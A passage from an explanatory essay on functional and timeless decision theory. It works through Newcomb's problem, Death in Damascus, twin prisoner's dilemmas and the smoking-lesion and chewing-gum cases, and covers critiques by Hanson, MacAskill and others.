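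In Fiona's graph, the output leads to both her act and the prediction, and the predictor is 99% accurate. If Fiona begins 60% confident that she will take one box, her probability that box B is full is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 59.8%.

She first sets the output to "one box". Her act follows the output, so in this hypothetical she certainly takes one box. The predictor's accuracy is not downstream of the output and stays at 99%. The prediction is downstream, so there is now a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw one box and filled box B. The expected payoff is

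0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She then goes back to the original graph and sets the output to "two boxes". The predictor is as accurate as before, but an accurate predictor now leaves the box empty, so the chance that it is full is 1%. The expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Fiona takes one box. The table compares her two hypotheticals with those of a CDT agent who starts with the same beliefs and graph but sets the act instead of the decision algorithm's output.

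| | Output set to one box | Output set to two boxes | Act set to one box | Act set to two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the output is "one box" | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that she takes one box | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance that box B is full | 99% | 1% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Expected payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 | $598,000 | $599,000 |

When the CDT agent sets her act, the probabilities of her algorithm's possible outputs stay the same. She therefore imagines, in part, a case where her act differs from her algorithm's output, while the predictor responds to the algorithm.

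Fiona's totals are the same as an EDT agent's, but she reaches them differently. Her initial 60% credence does not appear in either sum, because setting the output replaces her beliefs about it. If she had started out certain that she would take both boxes, she would still have calculated $990,000 and $11,000, whereas an EDT agent with that certainty cannot evaluate one-boxing.

### Why the arrows into the output must go

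No arrows lead into the output node in this simple graph, so step 3 has nothing to delete. A fuller graph would have arrows into the output from the agent's preferences, beliefs and estimates of each option's value. Drescher's example of two actions worth 7 and 6, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong if those arrows stay in place.

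Each action is numbered by its value, so the two are A7 and A6, and the relevant part of the agent's graph looks like this:

Value of A6 → Output → Act → Payoff

Value of A7 → Output

If she conditions on the output A6, she also updates her beliefs about the nodes upstream of it and concludes that A6 must be worth at least 7. But she knows that it is worth 6. These beliefs contradict each other, and an agent who reasons from a contradiction may choose anything.

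Surgery removes the rule "return the most valuable action" from the graph before she sets the output, so she can reason only forwards, from the output A6 to the act A6 to a payoff of 6. She does the same for A7, gets 7, and returns A7.

The inference that the agent blocks while deciding is a good one in other circumstances. Yudkowsky imagined that she chooses, forgets her choice, and then hears from a trustworthy witness that she chose A6. She should conclude that she had judged A6 to be the better action, because her choice is now a known fact and therefore evidence about what caused it. While she is still deciding, A6 is only a supposition, so it gives her no such evidence.

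Reasoning backwards can lose an agent money even when it involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she always takes the $1 unless a ray hits her. If she conditions on taking the $100, she infers that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. This makes her belief correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. If she instead evaluates the option by setting her output to "$100", the chance of a ray stays tiny, so she takes the $100.

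Cutting the output off from its causes also prevents a regress. To evaluate an option in a world that contains predictors, the agent needs to know what her algorithm returns, but she is running the algorithm to find that out. She would never finish if she had to compute the output first. By assuming an output, she can complete each hypothetical without running the whole algorithm again inside it.

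The cut could also discard information that she needs, which is Yudkowsky's criticism of Bob, the causal decision theorist who had watched a thousand games. In TDT, the agent first conditions on what she knows about the starting state of her computation, such as her beliefs and preferences. Given these, the outside influences that shaped her decision through them give her no further information about it, and only the result of the computation remains uncertain. This works only if she can observe her own starting state, and Yudkowsky concedes that the theory as he formulated it does not cover an agent who cannot observe her own preferences.

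Drescher replied below the post that TDT does avoid the mistake, and suggested another way to describe the theory. An agent can think of herself as one physical being, rather than as an abstract computation, and change what she means by "if". To work out what would be true if she performed an act, she then considers everything downstream of the corresponding output, wherever something carries out her computation. He thought the two descriptions led to the same choices. His version makes it easier to compare TDT with CDT, since both then start from a physical act and differ over what would follow from it.

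### Wei Dai's doubt about causal graphs

In the same discussion, Dai questioned whether an agent needs causal graphs to get Drescher's example right. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT, he describes an agent with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The agent must choose an output string Y. Dai represents the world as a program that runs S at some point.

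For Drescher's example, this program needs only two lines. The first runs S on the information that each action is worth the number in its name, and the second converts the action that S returns into its value. To evaluate A6, the agent replaces S with the instruction "return A6" and follows the program to the end, without ever asking why S would have returned A6. The result is 6, and the same method gives 7 for A7.

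Dai's method has no graph, but replacing S with a fixed instruction removes the process that would have produced the output, just as deleting the arrows does. Yudkowsky agreed that graphs might be unnecessary for an agent who could run the entire world outside herself as a program. Other agents have to use simplified models, and they need rules about what they may infer from a supposition. Dai had left this to a component he called "mathematical intuition". Yudkowsky wanted to split that component in two. One part would find the right graph, though he had no account of how. The other would recompute the graph from a supposed output, and Pearl had already explained how to do that.

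After reading Pearl, Dai objected that an agent may sometimes want to make the inference that surgery blocks. Suppose someone very similar to the agent is about to face the same decision. When she predicts what would follow from choosing A6, perhaps she should assume that A6 is the better action, because she would then expect the other person to choose it too. She could drop the assumption after making the prediction and before evaluating the outcome. A TDT agent makes the same prediction without assuming anything about the value of A6, if her graph has an arrow from her output to the other person's choice.

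### Why not grab the second box?

Fiona knows how she reasons, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. It seems she could now also take the $1,000 in the other box. If she held the chance of a full box fixed at 99%, two-boxing would be worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she evaluates two-boxing differently. She sets the output to "two boxes", overriding her near-certainty that it is "one box", and recomputes the prediction. In that hypothetical, the chance of a full box is 1% and the expected payoff is again $11,000. She still believes that the box is probably full, and uses the 1% figure only to evaluate an option she is going to reject.

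If the argument "I'm sure to take one box, so I can safely take both" persuaded her, that reasoning would be part of the algorithm whose output the predictor forecast, and she would probably find the opaque box empty.

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still think Fiona used the wrong hypothetical. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, because taking both then guarantees an extra $1,000.

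### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein do not count Newcomb's problem as evidence for either side, because opinion on it is so divided. They rely instead on variants of a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day.

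In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts people's behaviour perfectly and writes the place of each appointment in a book beforehand. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities.

An FDT agent's graph has one arrow from her output to her act and another from her output to the entry in Death's book. If she sets the output to "stay", both she and Death are in Damascus, and she dies without spending anything. If she sets it to "flee", both are in Aleppo, and she dies $1,000 poorer. Since she dies either way, she stays and saves the $1,000.

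A CDT agent sets her act and leaves Death's location unchanged. She doesn't know where Death will be, but she knows that he has predicted her correctly, so her probability that he will be in Damascus equals p, her probability that she will stay there.

Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Soares and Levinstein follow her deliberation, using stakes a thousand times smaller. Suppose she starts out 90% sure she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so fleeing looks better. But noticing this makes her more confident she will flee, and so more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. If she becomes 90% sure of fleeing, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing only $99,000, so she wants to stay.

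James Joyce proposes that she gradually adjust her probabilities until the two options look equally good. If p is her probability that she will stay, this happens when (1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which gives p = 0.5005. At that point she values each option at $499,500, as though she had about an even chance of surviving, although she knows she is certain to die.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should then do. Joyce allows her to take either option, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what she should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that she tosses a mental coin biased to match her probabilities, and that Death can predict how it will land. On these assumptions, she flees 49.95% of the time and loses an average of $499.50 without improving her chance of survival.

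Gibbard and Harper do not regard her wavering as a defect in the theory. They think any reason she has to expect to go to one city is a reason to think she would live longer in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this follows only if she imagines changing her decision without changing what Death wrote in his book.

In a variant by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If an FDT agent sets her output to "buy the coin and go where it sends me", she has an even chance of surviving, and her expected payoff is $499,999 after the price of the coin. If she sets it to either city, she dies and gets nothing, so she buys the coin. A CDT agent always thinks it at least 50% likely that Death is in one of the two cities, so she values going to the other at $500,000 or more and declines to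 buy the coin.

Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they add a case that does not depend on how the agent resolves her indecision. Here survival is worth $1,000 and travelling to Aleppo is free, but she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
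|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. When an FDT agent sets her output, Death's location changes with it, which leaves only the three outcomes on the diagonal of the table. Going to either city yields $0 and climbing yields $500, so she climbs. An EDT agent would climb too, since climbing is evidence that Death is on Olympus. According to Soares and Levinstein, every standard version of CDT rules out climbing, and the only possible exception they know of is Spohn's.

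## Deciding which predictors and copies change with the output

The FDT agent climbs Olympus only because her graph has an arrow from her output to Death's forecast. Without that arrow, she would go to one of the cities, as a CDT agent does. So before she intervenes on her output, she has to decide which other people, machines and forecasts depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation she is looking for subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Soares and Levinstein write that such systems have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune have this relation, but two systems can have it without coming from the same factory or sharing any other history. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe discovered arithmetic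 independently, their calculators would still agree on 6,288 + 1,048.

Ordinary causation is a special case of dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies what a calculator shows would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for dependence. A calculator in Tokyo may happen to be pink like the one in Paris, but it would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

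The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call a psychological twin. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. CDT agents refuse, and both leave with $1,000. An FDT agent treats her algorithm's output as a parent of both acts, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who faces a good predictor has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind.

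They require an agent's hypotheticals to change everything that depends on her output and nothing else, but set aside how she can tell which things depend on it. Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript goes further, working through cases in which the agent and predictor gradually become less alike.

### From exact copies to rough forecasts

Andy's simulated copy is the easiest case because it runs the same computation on the same input. Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should not evaluate an option by imagining a world in which she can already see a contradiction. A world where Andy takes one box and his faithful copy takes two contains such a contradiction, so the two choices share a parent in Yudkowsky's graph.

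A predictor can also reach the same answer in fewer steps. In a well-known story, the young Gauss saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050, without adding them one by one. A predictor might similarly skip every part of Andy's thinking that provably makes no difference to his choice. If Andy's taking one box implies that her calculation returns "one box", and his taking both implies that it returns "both", then the two results must have the same probability. Yudkowsky treats them as a single node, even though her calculation may finish sooner.

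Often there is no such proof. Suppose the real Andy sits in a room with green walls and the simulated Andy in a room with blue ones. The colours are different inputs, so strictly speaking these are two different computations. But we would still expect both Andys to make the same choice, because the colour of the walls seems irrelevant to Newcomb's problem. A predictor could simulate a million Andys in rooms of every colour except green. If 999 in every 1,000 took one box, she could be 99.9% confident that the Andy in the green room would too.

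This fails if Andy knows that only the real room is green, because he could then take two boxes in that room and one in every other. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, makes the same exception for an agent clever enough to detect whether she is in the simulation. The forecast might also fail if Andy were so undecided that tiny disturbances in his brain could change his choice, with perhaps 70% of the simulations choosing one option and 30% the other. Yudkowsky doubts that many people are this undecided, since opinions on Newcomb's problem tend to be strong. He would be sceptical of a report that somebody could predict a person's choice with 90% accuracy after talking to them for an hour, but he could be convinced.

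A predictor that is only probably right is harder to represent in a causal graph. Giving Andy's output and the predictor's calculation separate, unconnected nodes would wrongly make them independent, while giving them a shared node would mean the predictor could never be wrong. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He compares the predictor's method to the Rabin–Miller test, which mathematicians use to get strong but fallible evidence about a fixed fact, namely whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime passes one round with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes ten independent rounds less than once in a million times.

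Yudkowsky gives a practical reason for pointing the arrow from Andy to the predictor. If someone altered a parameter in Andy's algorithm, the predictor would change her simulation to match, but Andy would not change if she altered her simulation. This supports the arrow less than it seems to, because altering a parameter gives Andy a different algorithm, whereas surgery on the output node keeps the algorithm the same and changes its output. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and again blames the poor fit between causal graphs and mathematics. He adds that if the arrow ever led an agent to assign a high probability to a world she could know to be improbable, someone would have to find a better method.

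The agent may also be unsure what the predictor is computing. Yudkowsky handles this with a gating variable, a node whose value determines whether another arrow has any effect:

Output → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

Predictor's method → Prediction

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the predictor's method tracks the agent's output perfectly and an 80% chance that she tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The output does not affect which method she uses, so these chances stay the same in both hypotheticals.

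One box: 0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0.8 × $500,000 = $600,000

Two boxes: 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $501,000 = $401,000

With these payoffs, the agent should take one box whenever the chance that the method tracks her output is above 0.1%, so she can know what to do even if she is very unsure about the predictor.

### How strong the link must be for cooperation

Other payoffs require a stronger link. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 5. With probability r, the other player's choice changes with the agent's output and always matches it. Otherwise, the other player cooperates with probability c, regardless of the agent's output.

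Cooperate: 3r + (1 − r) × 3c

Refuse: r + (1 − r) × (1 + 4c)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that cooperating is better when

2r > (1 − r)(1 + c)

or equivalently when r is greater than (1 + c) / (3 + c). The table gives the expected scores for r = 0.4.

| Chance c that an independent player cooperates | Score for cooperating | Score for refusing | Value of r above which cooperating is better |
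|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1/2 |

The threshold rises with c because refusing gains 2 points against an independent player who cooperates, but only 1 point against one who refuses. In the twins' dilemma, refusing gains $1,000 against any independent player, so c makes no difference and the agent should cooperate whenever r is above 0.001.

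To estimate r, the agent has to know why the other player's choices resemble hers, because r can't be inferred from how often they agree. Two strangers who each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other, will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), even though r is zero. Against such a stranger, cooperating scores 2.7 on average and refusing scores 4.6.

Gary Drescher raised the difficulty of partial resemblance in a comment on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He imagined playing a single round against Yudkowsky, with each understanding how the other reasons. Drescher thought they would both cooperate because, at some level of abstraction, they carry out the same decision computation. But each wants points for himself, and the computation they share favours neither of them. Drescher was therefore reluctant to say that he *was* the shared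 computation, which is one reason he preferred to start from a physical being's act. He could then infer the link between the players from the game instead of assuming it in his definition of himself.

His version still needs a way to choose how abstractly to describe the computation. Every player carries out the computation "do what seems best", including a CDT agent who is certain to refuse, but no two people have ever carried out the same computation if it is described in enough detail. The agent's estimate of r could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the description she picks.

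### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson (2009), in *What Program Are You?*, argued that this problem affects every use of the theory. TDT assumes that an agent implements one particular computation, but we can divide any physical object into a program and its data in many ways. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and differs only in its data, the arrangement of its particles. An agent who accepted this description would choose as if she controlled everything in the universe. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data, and an agent who accepted this description would choose as if she controlled only herself.

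In the discussion below Hanson's post, Yudkowsky replied that the output node stands for the result of one equation, TDT's formula for expected utility, rather than the output of a whole brain. He compared supposing a result for this equation to seeing a 6 after typing "3 + 3" into a pocket calculator. We can take the display as showing what 3 + 3 is, what 2 × 3 is, or how a circuit of this design behaves. We may infer different things about a second calculator from each interpretation, but if we reason soundly, these inferences will never contradict one another. So we don't have to decide which computation the calculator is "really" performing.

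On this view, two different computations can be logically linked. Mathematicians knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved either. Similarly, an agent might work out that if her equation returns "cooperate", some different program must return "cooperate" too. If she overlooks such a link, she may do worse, but she will not contradict herself. She also will not control the laws of physics. She could do that only if she knew that physics ruled out one of her options, and then she would already know that she was not going to choose it.

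A commenter asked whether a player whose opponent runs a similar but not identical program should regard herself as controlling both players or only one. Yudkowsky answered that a spectator who was told one player's move would have the same difficulty inferring the other's. He concluded that the problem belongs to the general theory of reasoning about logical facts. TDT assumes a component that can do such reasoning, and he labelled this component "magic" as a reminder that he did not know how it would work. He also left open what the output node should stand for when an agent can only approximate the equation, as any real agent must.

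Others suggested that the agent should take the division into program and data as given, as a Bayesian does her initial probabilities. One of them proposed that the program consists of whatever the agent fully controls and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem, and that everything else is data. For a company choosing how to act in a market, the program might be its whole management. If office politics matter, the program is only the manager who is deciding. Another pointed out that CDT also relies on a division it does not supply. CDT's formula allows a player in the prisoner's dilemma to list all four combinations of moves as her own options, though nobody does so.

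These suggestions work best for an artificial agent, whose designers have already separated its program from its data. They determine where the agent's own program ends, but not whether a machine someone else built is also running it.

### The calculator with the minus signs

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that this last question has an answer. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the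 same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret their displays.

He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Under one interpretation of the symbols, the predictor is running the agent's algorithm, so the agent should take one box. Under another, she is not, so the agent should take both. If the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, FDT does not determine what the agent should do, even in the case meant to motivate it.

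MacAskill considers the reply that philosophers might find an objective account of when a physical process carries out a computation. Most existing accounts match physical states with computational states, and there are usually many ways to do this, so on these accounts a single process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might match the agent's decision algorithm, in which case she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output.

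Abram Demski, who defends FDT, accepted in the comments on MacAskill's critique that an account of computation with this consequence would fail, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding a satisfactory account. But he thought that we need facts about computation anyway. For example, it seems to him that whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, not what it is made of. He also suggested that hypotheticals about algorithms might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. Two people could then draw different graphs of the same problem without either being wrong about an objective fact. He conceded that this adds to the indeterminacy Bayesians already accept, and that more indeterminacy is worse.

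Demski also questioned whether causal links are any easier to identify. If a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, its opponent always makes the same move it does. Demski thinks the robot might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than to work out that they run on separate computers with no causal connection.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, attempts the kind of account MacAskill asks for. The agent's hypotheses cover physical states and the results of computations together. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out. The agent can use this to locate itself in the world without anyone labeling the programs in advance.

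### Tests for a shared procedure

The argument revived in the summer of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog pointed out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that even a settled test for whether two algorithms are the same would not be enough, because few predictors run exactly the agent's algorithm. He sees no fact that could determine whether his brother's decision function would return something else if his own did. He could ask what learning his own output would lead him to expect of his brother, but that would count every correlation and turn FDT into a version of EDT. The theory needs a link between algorithms that is stronger than correlation and weaker than identity.

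He also imagines someone who is psychologically identical to him until the moment they play the prisoner's dilemma, and who then refuses to cooperate. Apparently he should refuse too. But then the two have behaved identically, which suggests that they share an algorithm and that he should have cooperated. The puzzle is less serious if the graph gives each player's act its own source of error. Two people in the same state can then occasionally act differently, and an agent who has not yet seen the other's move needs only the probability that this will happen.

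A commenter on the post answered the question about sameness by proposing that two calculators are linked if knowing what one displays helps us work out what the other displays. The foreign calculator passes this test whatever its minus sign means, because we can get our answer from its display by changing the sign. The test is useful only when the answer is not already obvious, as is the case for an agent who is still deciding what to do.

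To show that this need not rely on statistical correlation, the commenter described a prisoner's dilemma between twins. One sits in a red room and runs on a program written in C. The other sits in a blue room and runs on the same program written in "c", an imaginary language that swaps the roles of capital and small letters.

1. Suppose that the first twin's procedure returns "cooperate". There is then a complete record of the steps by which it did so.
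2. Swap the words "red" and "blue" throughout that record. It is still a valid record of the same procedure, so the procedure also cooperates in a blue room when the other player's room is red.
3. Translating a program from C into "c" never changes what it does. So the second twin cooperates too.

The same steps show that if one twin refuses, so does the other. The first twin therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual refusal, and cooperates. This replaces Yudkowsky's expectation about the colour of the walls with a proof, as long as the program treats both colours the same. Nobody has to decide whether the C and "c" versions count as one program or two.

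*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turns a similar idea into a general procedure. Two functions f and g count as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. In symbols,

g(σ(x)) = τ(f(x))

where σ relabels inputs and τ relabels outputs. For MacAskill's calculators, σ changes nothing and τ changes the sign. The relabelling may cover only part of what the systems do. Two negotiators from the same culture, for instance, might be equivalent only in how they respond to an insultingly low offer.

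A pragmatic FDT agent first finds the best option according to CDT. She then looks for systems that are probably equivalent to her own decision process, and asks what she would gain if her choice also set theirs. She weights this gain by the probability that they are equivalent, and assumes that if they are not, the world will behave as CDT says. She departs from CDT's advice only if the result is better than that of the CDT option. In the prisoner's dilemma with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability of equivalence corresponds to r.

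The agent uses ordinary methods to look for systems equivalent to her own decision process. Identical code on two machines should give identical results unless something like a hardware fault interferes. Two sorting programs may use different methods yet always produce the same list. When she cannot see inside a system, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from that of her own process. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check their record and run randomised trials to test whether the forecasts merely follow some trait that goes with the choice.

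Relabelling can make unrelated events appear equivalent. In a single choice between two options, any event with two possible results will match the agent's decision if we can pick the labels afterwards. When a coin has landed heads, we can label heads "cooperate" if she cooperated and "refuse" if she refused. In a real equivalence, one set of labels, fixed in advance, keeps working over many different inputs, which is why the search for a counterexample matters. Even then, the agent has tested the other system only on other occasions, and has to assume that the match will hold on this one.

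This also limits the problem posed by the American economy. Someone who already knew the agent's decision could label the economy's states to match it, but those labels would not help the agent infer anything about the economy from supposing a particular output. *Pragmatic FDT* requires an equivalence that the agent can understand and exploit, and nobody has proposed one between a brain and an economy.

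The drawback is that the procedure is no longer meant to track a fact about which algorithms are the same. Agents with different abilities will find different equivalences, and may be right to make different choices in the same problem. An agent who finds none will follow CDT and take both boxes, even if the predictor has simulated her perfectly.

Game theorists have studied a setting where players have much better evidence about each other because each submits a program that can read the other's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, the programs cooperated only if their code was identical, so a trivial difference could prevent cooperation. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues designed programs that cooperate even when their code differs, and in 2019 Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited computing resources.

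## When the output and the payoffs are also linked by another route

Even when an agent knows exactly which predictors and copies depend on her output, something else may connect her choice with her payoffs. A gene may incline people to choose one way and also make them ill, or a predictor may base forecasts on that gene and ignore everyone's reasoning. Setting the agent's output leaves the gene, the illness and the forecast unchanged, because none of them is downstream of the output node. This gives a sensible answer in some graphs, but in others a small change in which node the predictor observes reverses the answer.

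### A gene that affects both the choice and the outcome

The best-known case of a shared cause involves smoking, but Yudkowsky prefers chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find that hard to set aside. In his version, a study shows that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and gives the death rate for each group:

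| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Gum lowers the death rate in both rows of the table. But the gene that makes people vulnerable to abscesses also gives them a taste for gum, so chewers die more often overall. Yudkowsky's first study puts the overall death rates at 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers, which is inconsistent with the table, where at most 89% of chewers and at least 11% of non-chewers die. If 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene, the overall death rates are 80.9% and 19.8%.

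An agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene must decide whether to chew. If she follows EDT, she weights each row by the probability of the gene given her choice:

Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Don't chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

She avoids gum. If she follows CDT, she cuts the arrow from the gene to her choice and uses the same probability of the gene, 50%, for both options:

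Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She chews, and most people would agree with her. Nozick described cases like this in the paper that introduced Newcomb's problem, and asked one-boxers to explain why they would choose the dominated option in Newcomb's problem but not in these cases. Gibbard and Harper thought that the two problems had the same structure.

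Yudkowsky begins his answer by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. She would see no point in binding herself to avoid gum, because she was born with or without the gene. So even a causal decision theorist has a reason to treat the two problems differently.

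To draw the difference in a graph, Yudkowsky first asks how chewing could have become correlated with the gene. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the two studies would chew gum, and chewing would not be evidence of anything. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene follow EDT (computation E) and avoid gum, while carriers follow a different theory (computation X) and chew it.

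Gene → Throat abscess

Gene → Choice → Throat abscess

Output of E → Choice

Output of X → Choice

The gene determines which computation a person's brain carries out, so a carrier's choice follows the output of X and anyone else's follows the output of E. But no arrow runs from the gene to either output, because the gene has no influence over the result of either computation. Similarly, someone using a calculator can choose whether it works out 678 × 987 or 678 × 986, but can't change what either product is.

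In Yudkowsky's example, a carrier named Louie sets the output of X. If he sets it to "chew", all carriers chew and 89% of them die. If he sets it to "avoid", all carriers avoid gum and 99% die. He has the gene either way, so he chews. If X returned "avoid", nobody in this population would chew gum, and avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. Someone who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that X returns one answer for her and the opposite answer for every other carrier. Yudkowsky compares this to a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, who imagines choosing differently from a faithful simulation of herself.

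If Louie doesn't know whether he is a carrier, setting the output of X still favours chewing, but by less. Setting that output changes what he does only if he runs X. If he thinks he has the gene with probability g, chewing lowers his risk of death by 10g percentage points.

### The smoking lesion in dollars

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar calculation for the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

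Gibbard and Harper pointed out that renaming the variables in Newcomb's problem gives this one. The predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. EDT and CDT agents can therefore reuse their earlier calculations. The EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. The CDT agent finds that smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance of cancer, so she smokes.

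Fiona, the FDT agent, can't reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem, where her output has an arrow to the prediction. Her output has no arrow to the cancer, because a tumour's growth doesn't involve computing her decision. The lesion also affects what she wants, so Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible utility functions, with smoking worth $1,000 in one and −$1 in the other. Each function gives her a different decision function with its own output node.

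Lesion → Cancer → Payoff

Lesion → Act → Payoff

Output of the function that likes smoking → Act

Output of the function that dislikes smoking → Act

The lesion determines which of the two outputs controls her act. Fiona in fact runs the function that likes smoking, but she cannot observe this. Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that the other function would return "smoke". She sets the output of the function she is running:

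Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance without it. Her output doesn't change p, so the two lines differ only by p × $1,000. If she thinks it 20% likely that she has the lesion, the expected value of smoking is $200 higher. The remaining 80% adds nothing to the difference, because without the lesion the output she is setting would not control what she does.

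Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that the problem is contrived, because it requires agents who choose without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that it is unfair to EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking could not be evidence of the lesion. An EDT agent goes wrong only if she lives among people who decide by another method and doesn't realise they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

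Shared causes can also occur without hidden desires. Yudkowsky retells a 2004 puzzle by Weiner about a world where some people are robots and most people don't know whether they are. Robots have rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue, and their programming makes them jump into mineshafts to save people. Humans nearly always look for a rope instead. A woman whose friend has fallen down a shaft could reason that people who jump are almost always robots, so she would be safe if she jumped. But if she works out the consequences by setting her output to "jump", her probability of being a robot doesn't change, so she should look for a rope unless robots are common.

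### Predictors who look at a trait

The gum and lesion cases involve no predictor. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill considers predictors whose methods also have little to do with the agent's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor might ask only where each player comes from. Or she might rely on how the player has behaved in the past. Her predictions need to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so an FDT agent would usually treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. FDT would then fail to recommend one-boxing in most cases of the problem that is supposed to motivate it.

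Suppose that 90 out of 100 Scots take one box and 90 out of 100 English players take both, and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. She is then right 90% of the time.

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots (box B full) | 90 players, $1,000,000 each | 10 players, $1,001,000 each |
| English (box B empty) | 10 players, $0 each | 90 players, $1,000 each |

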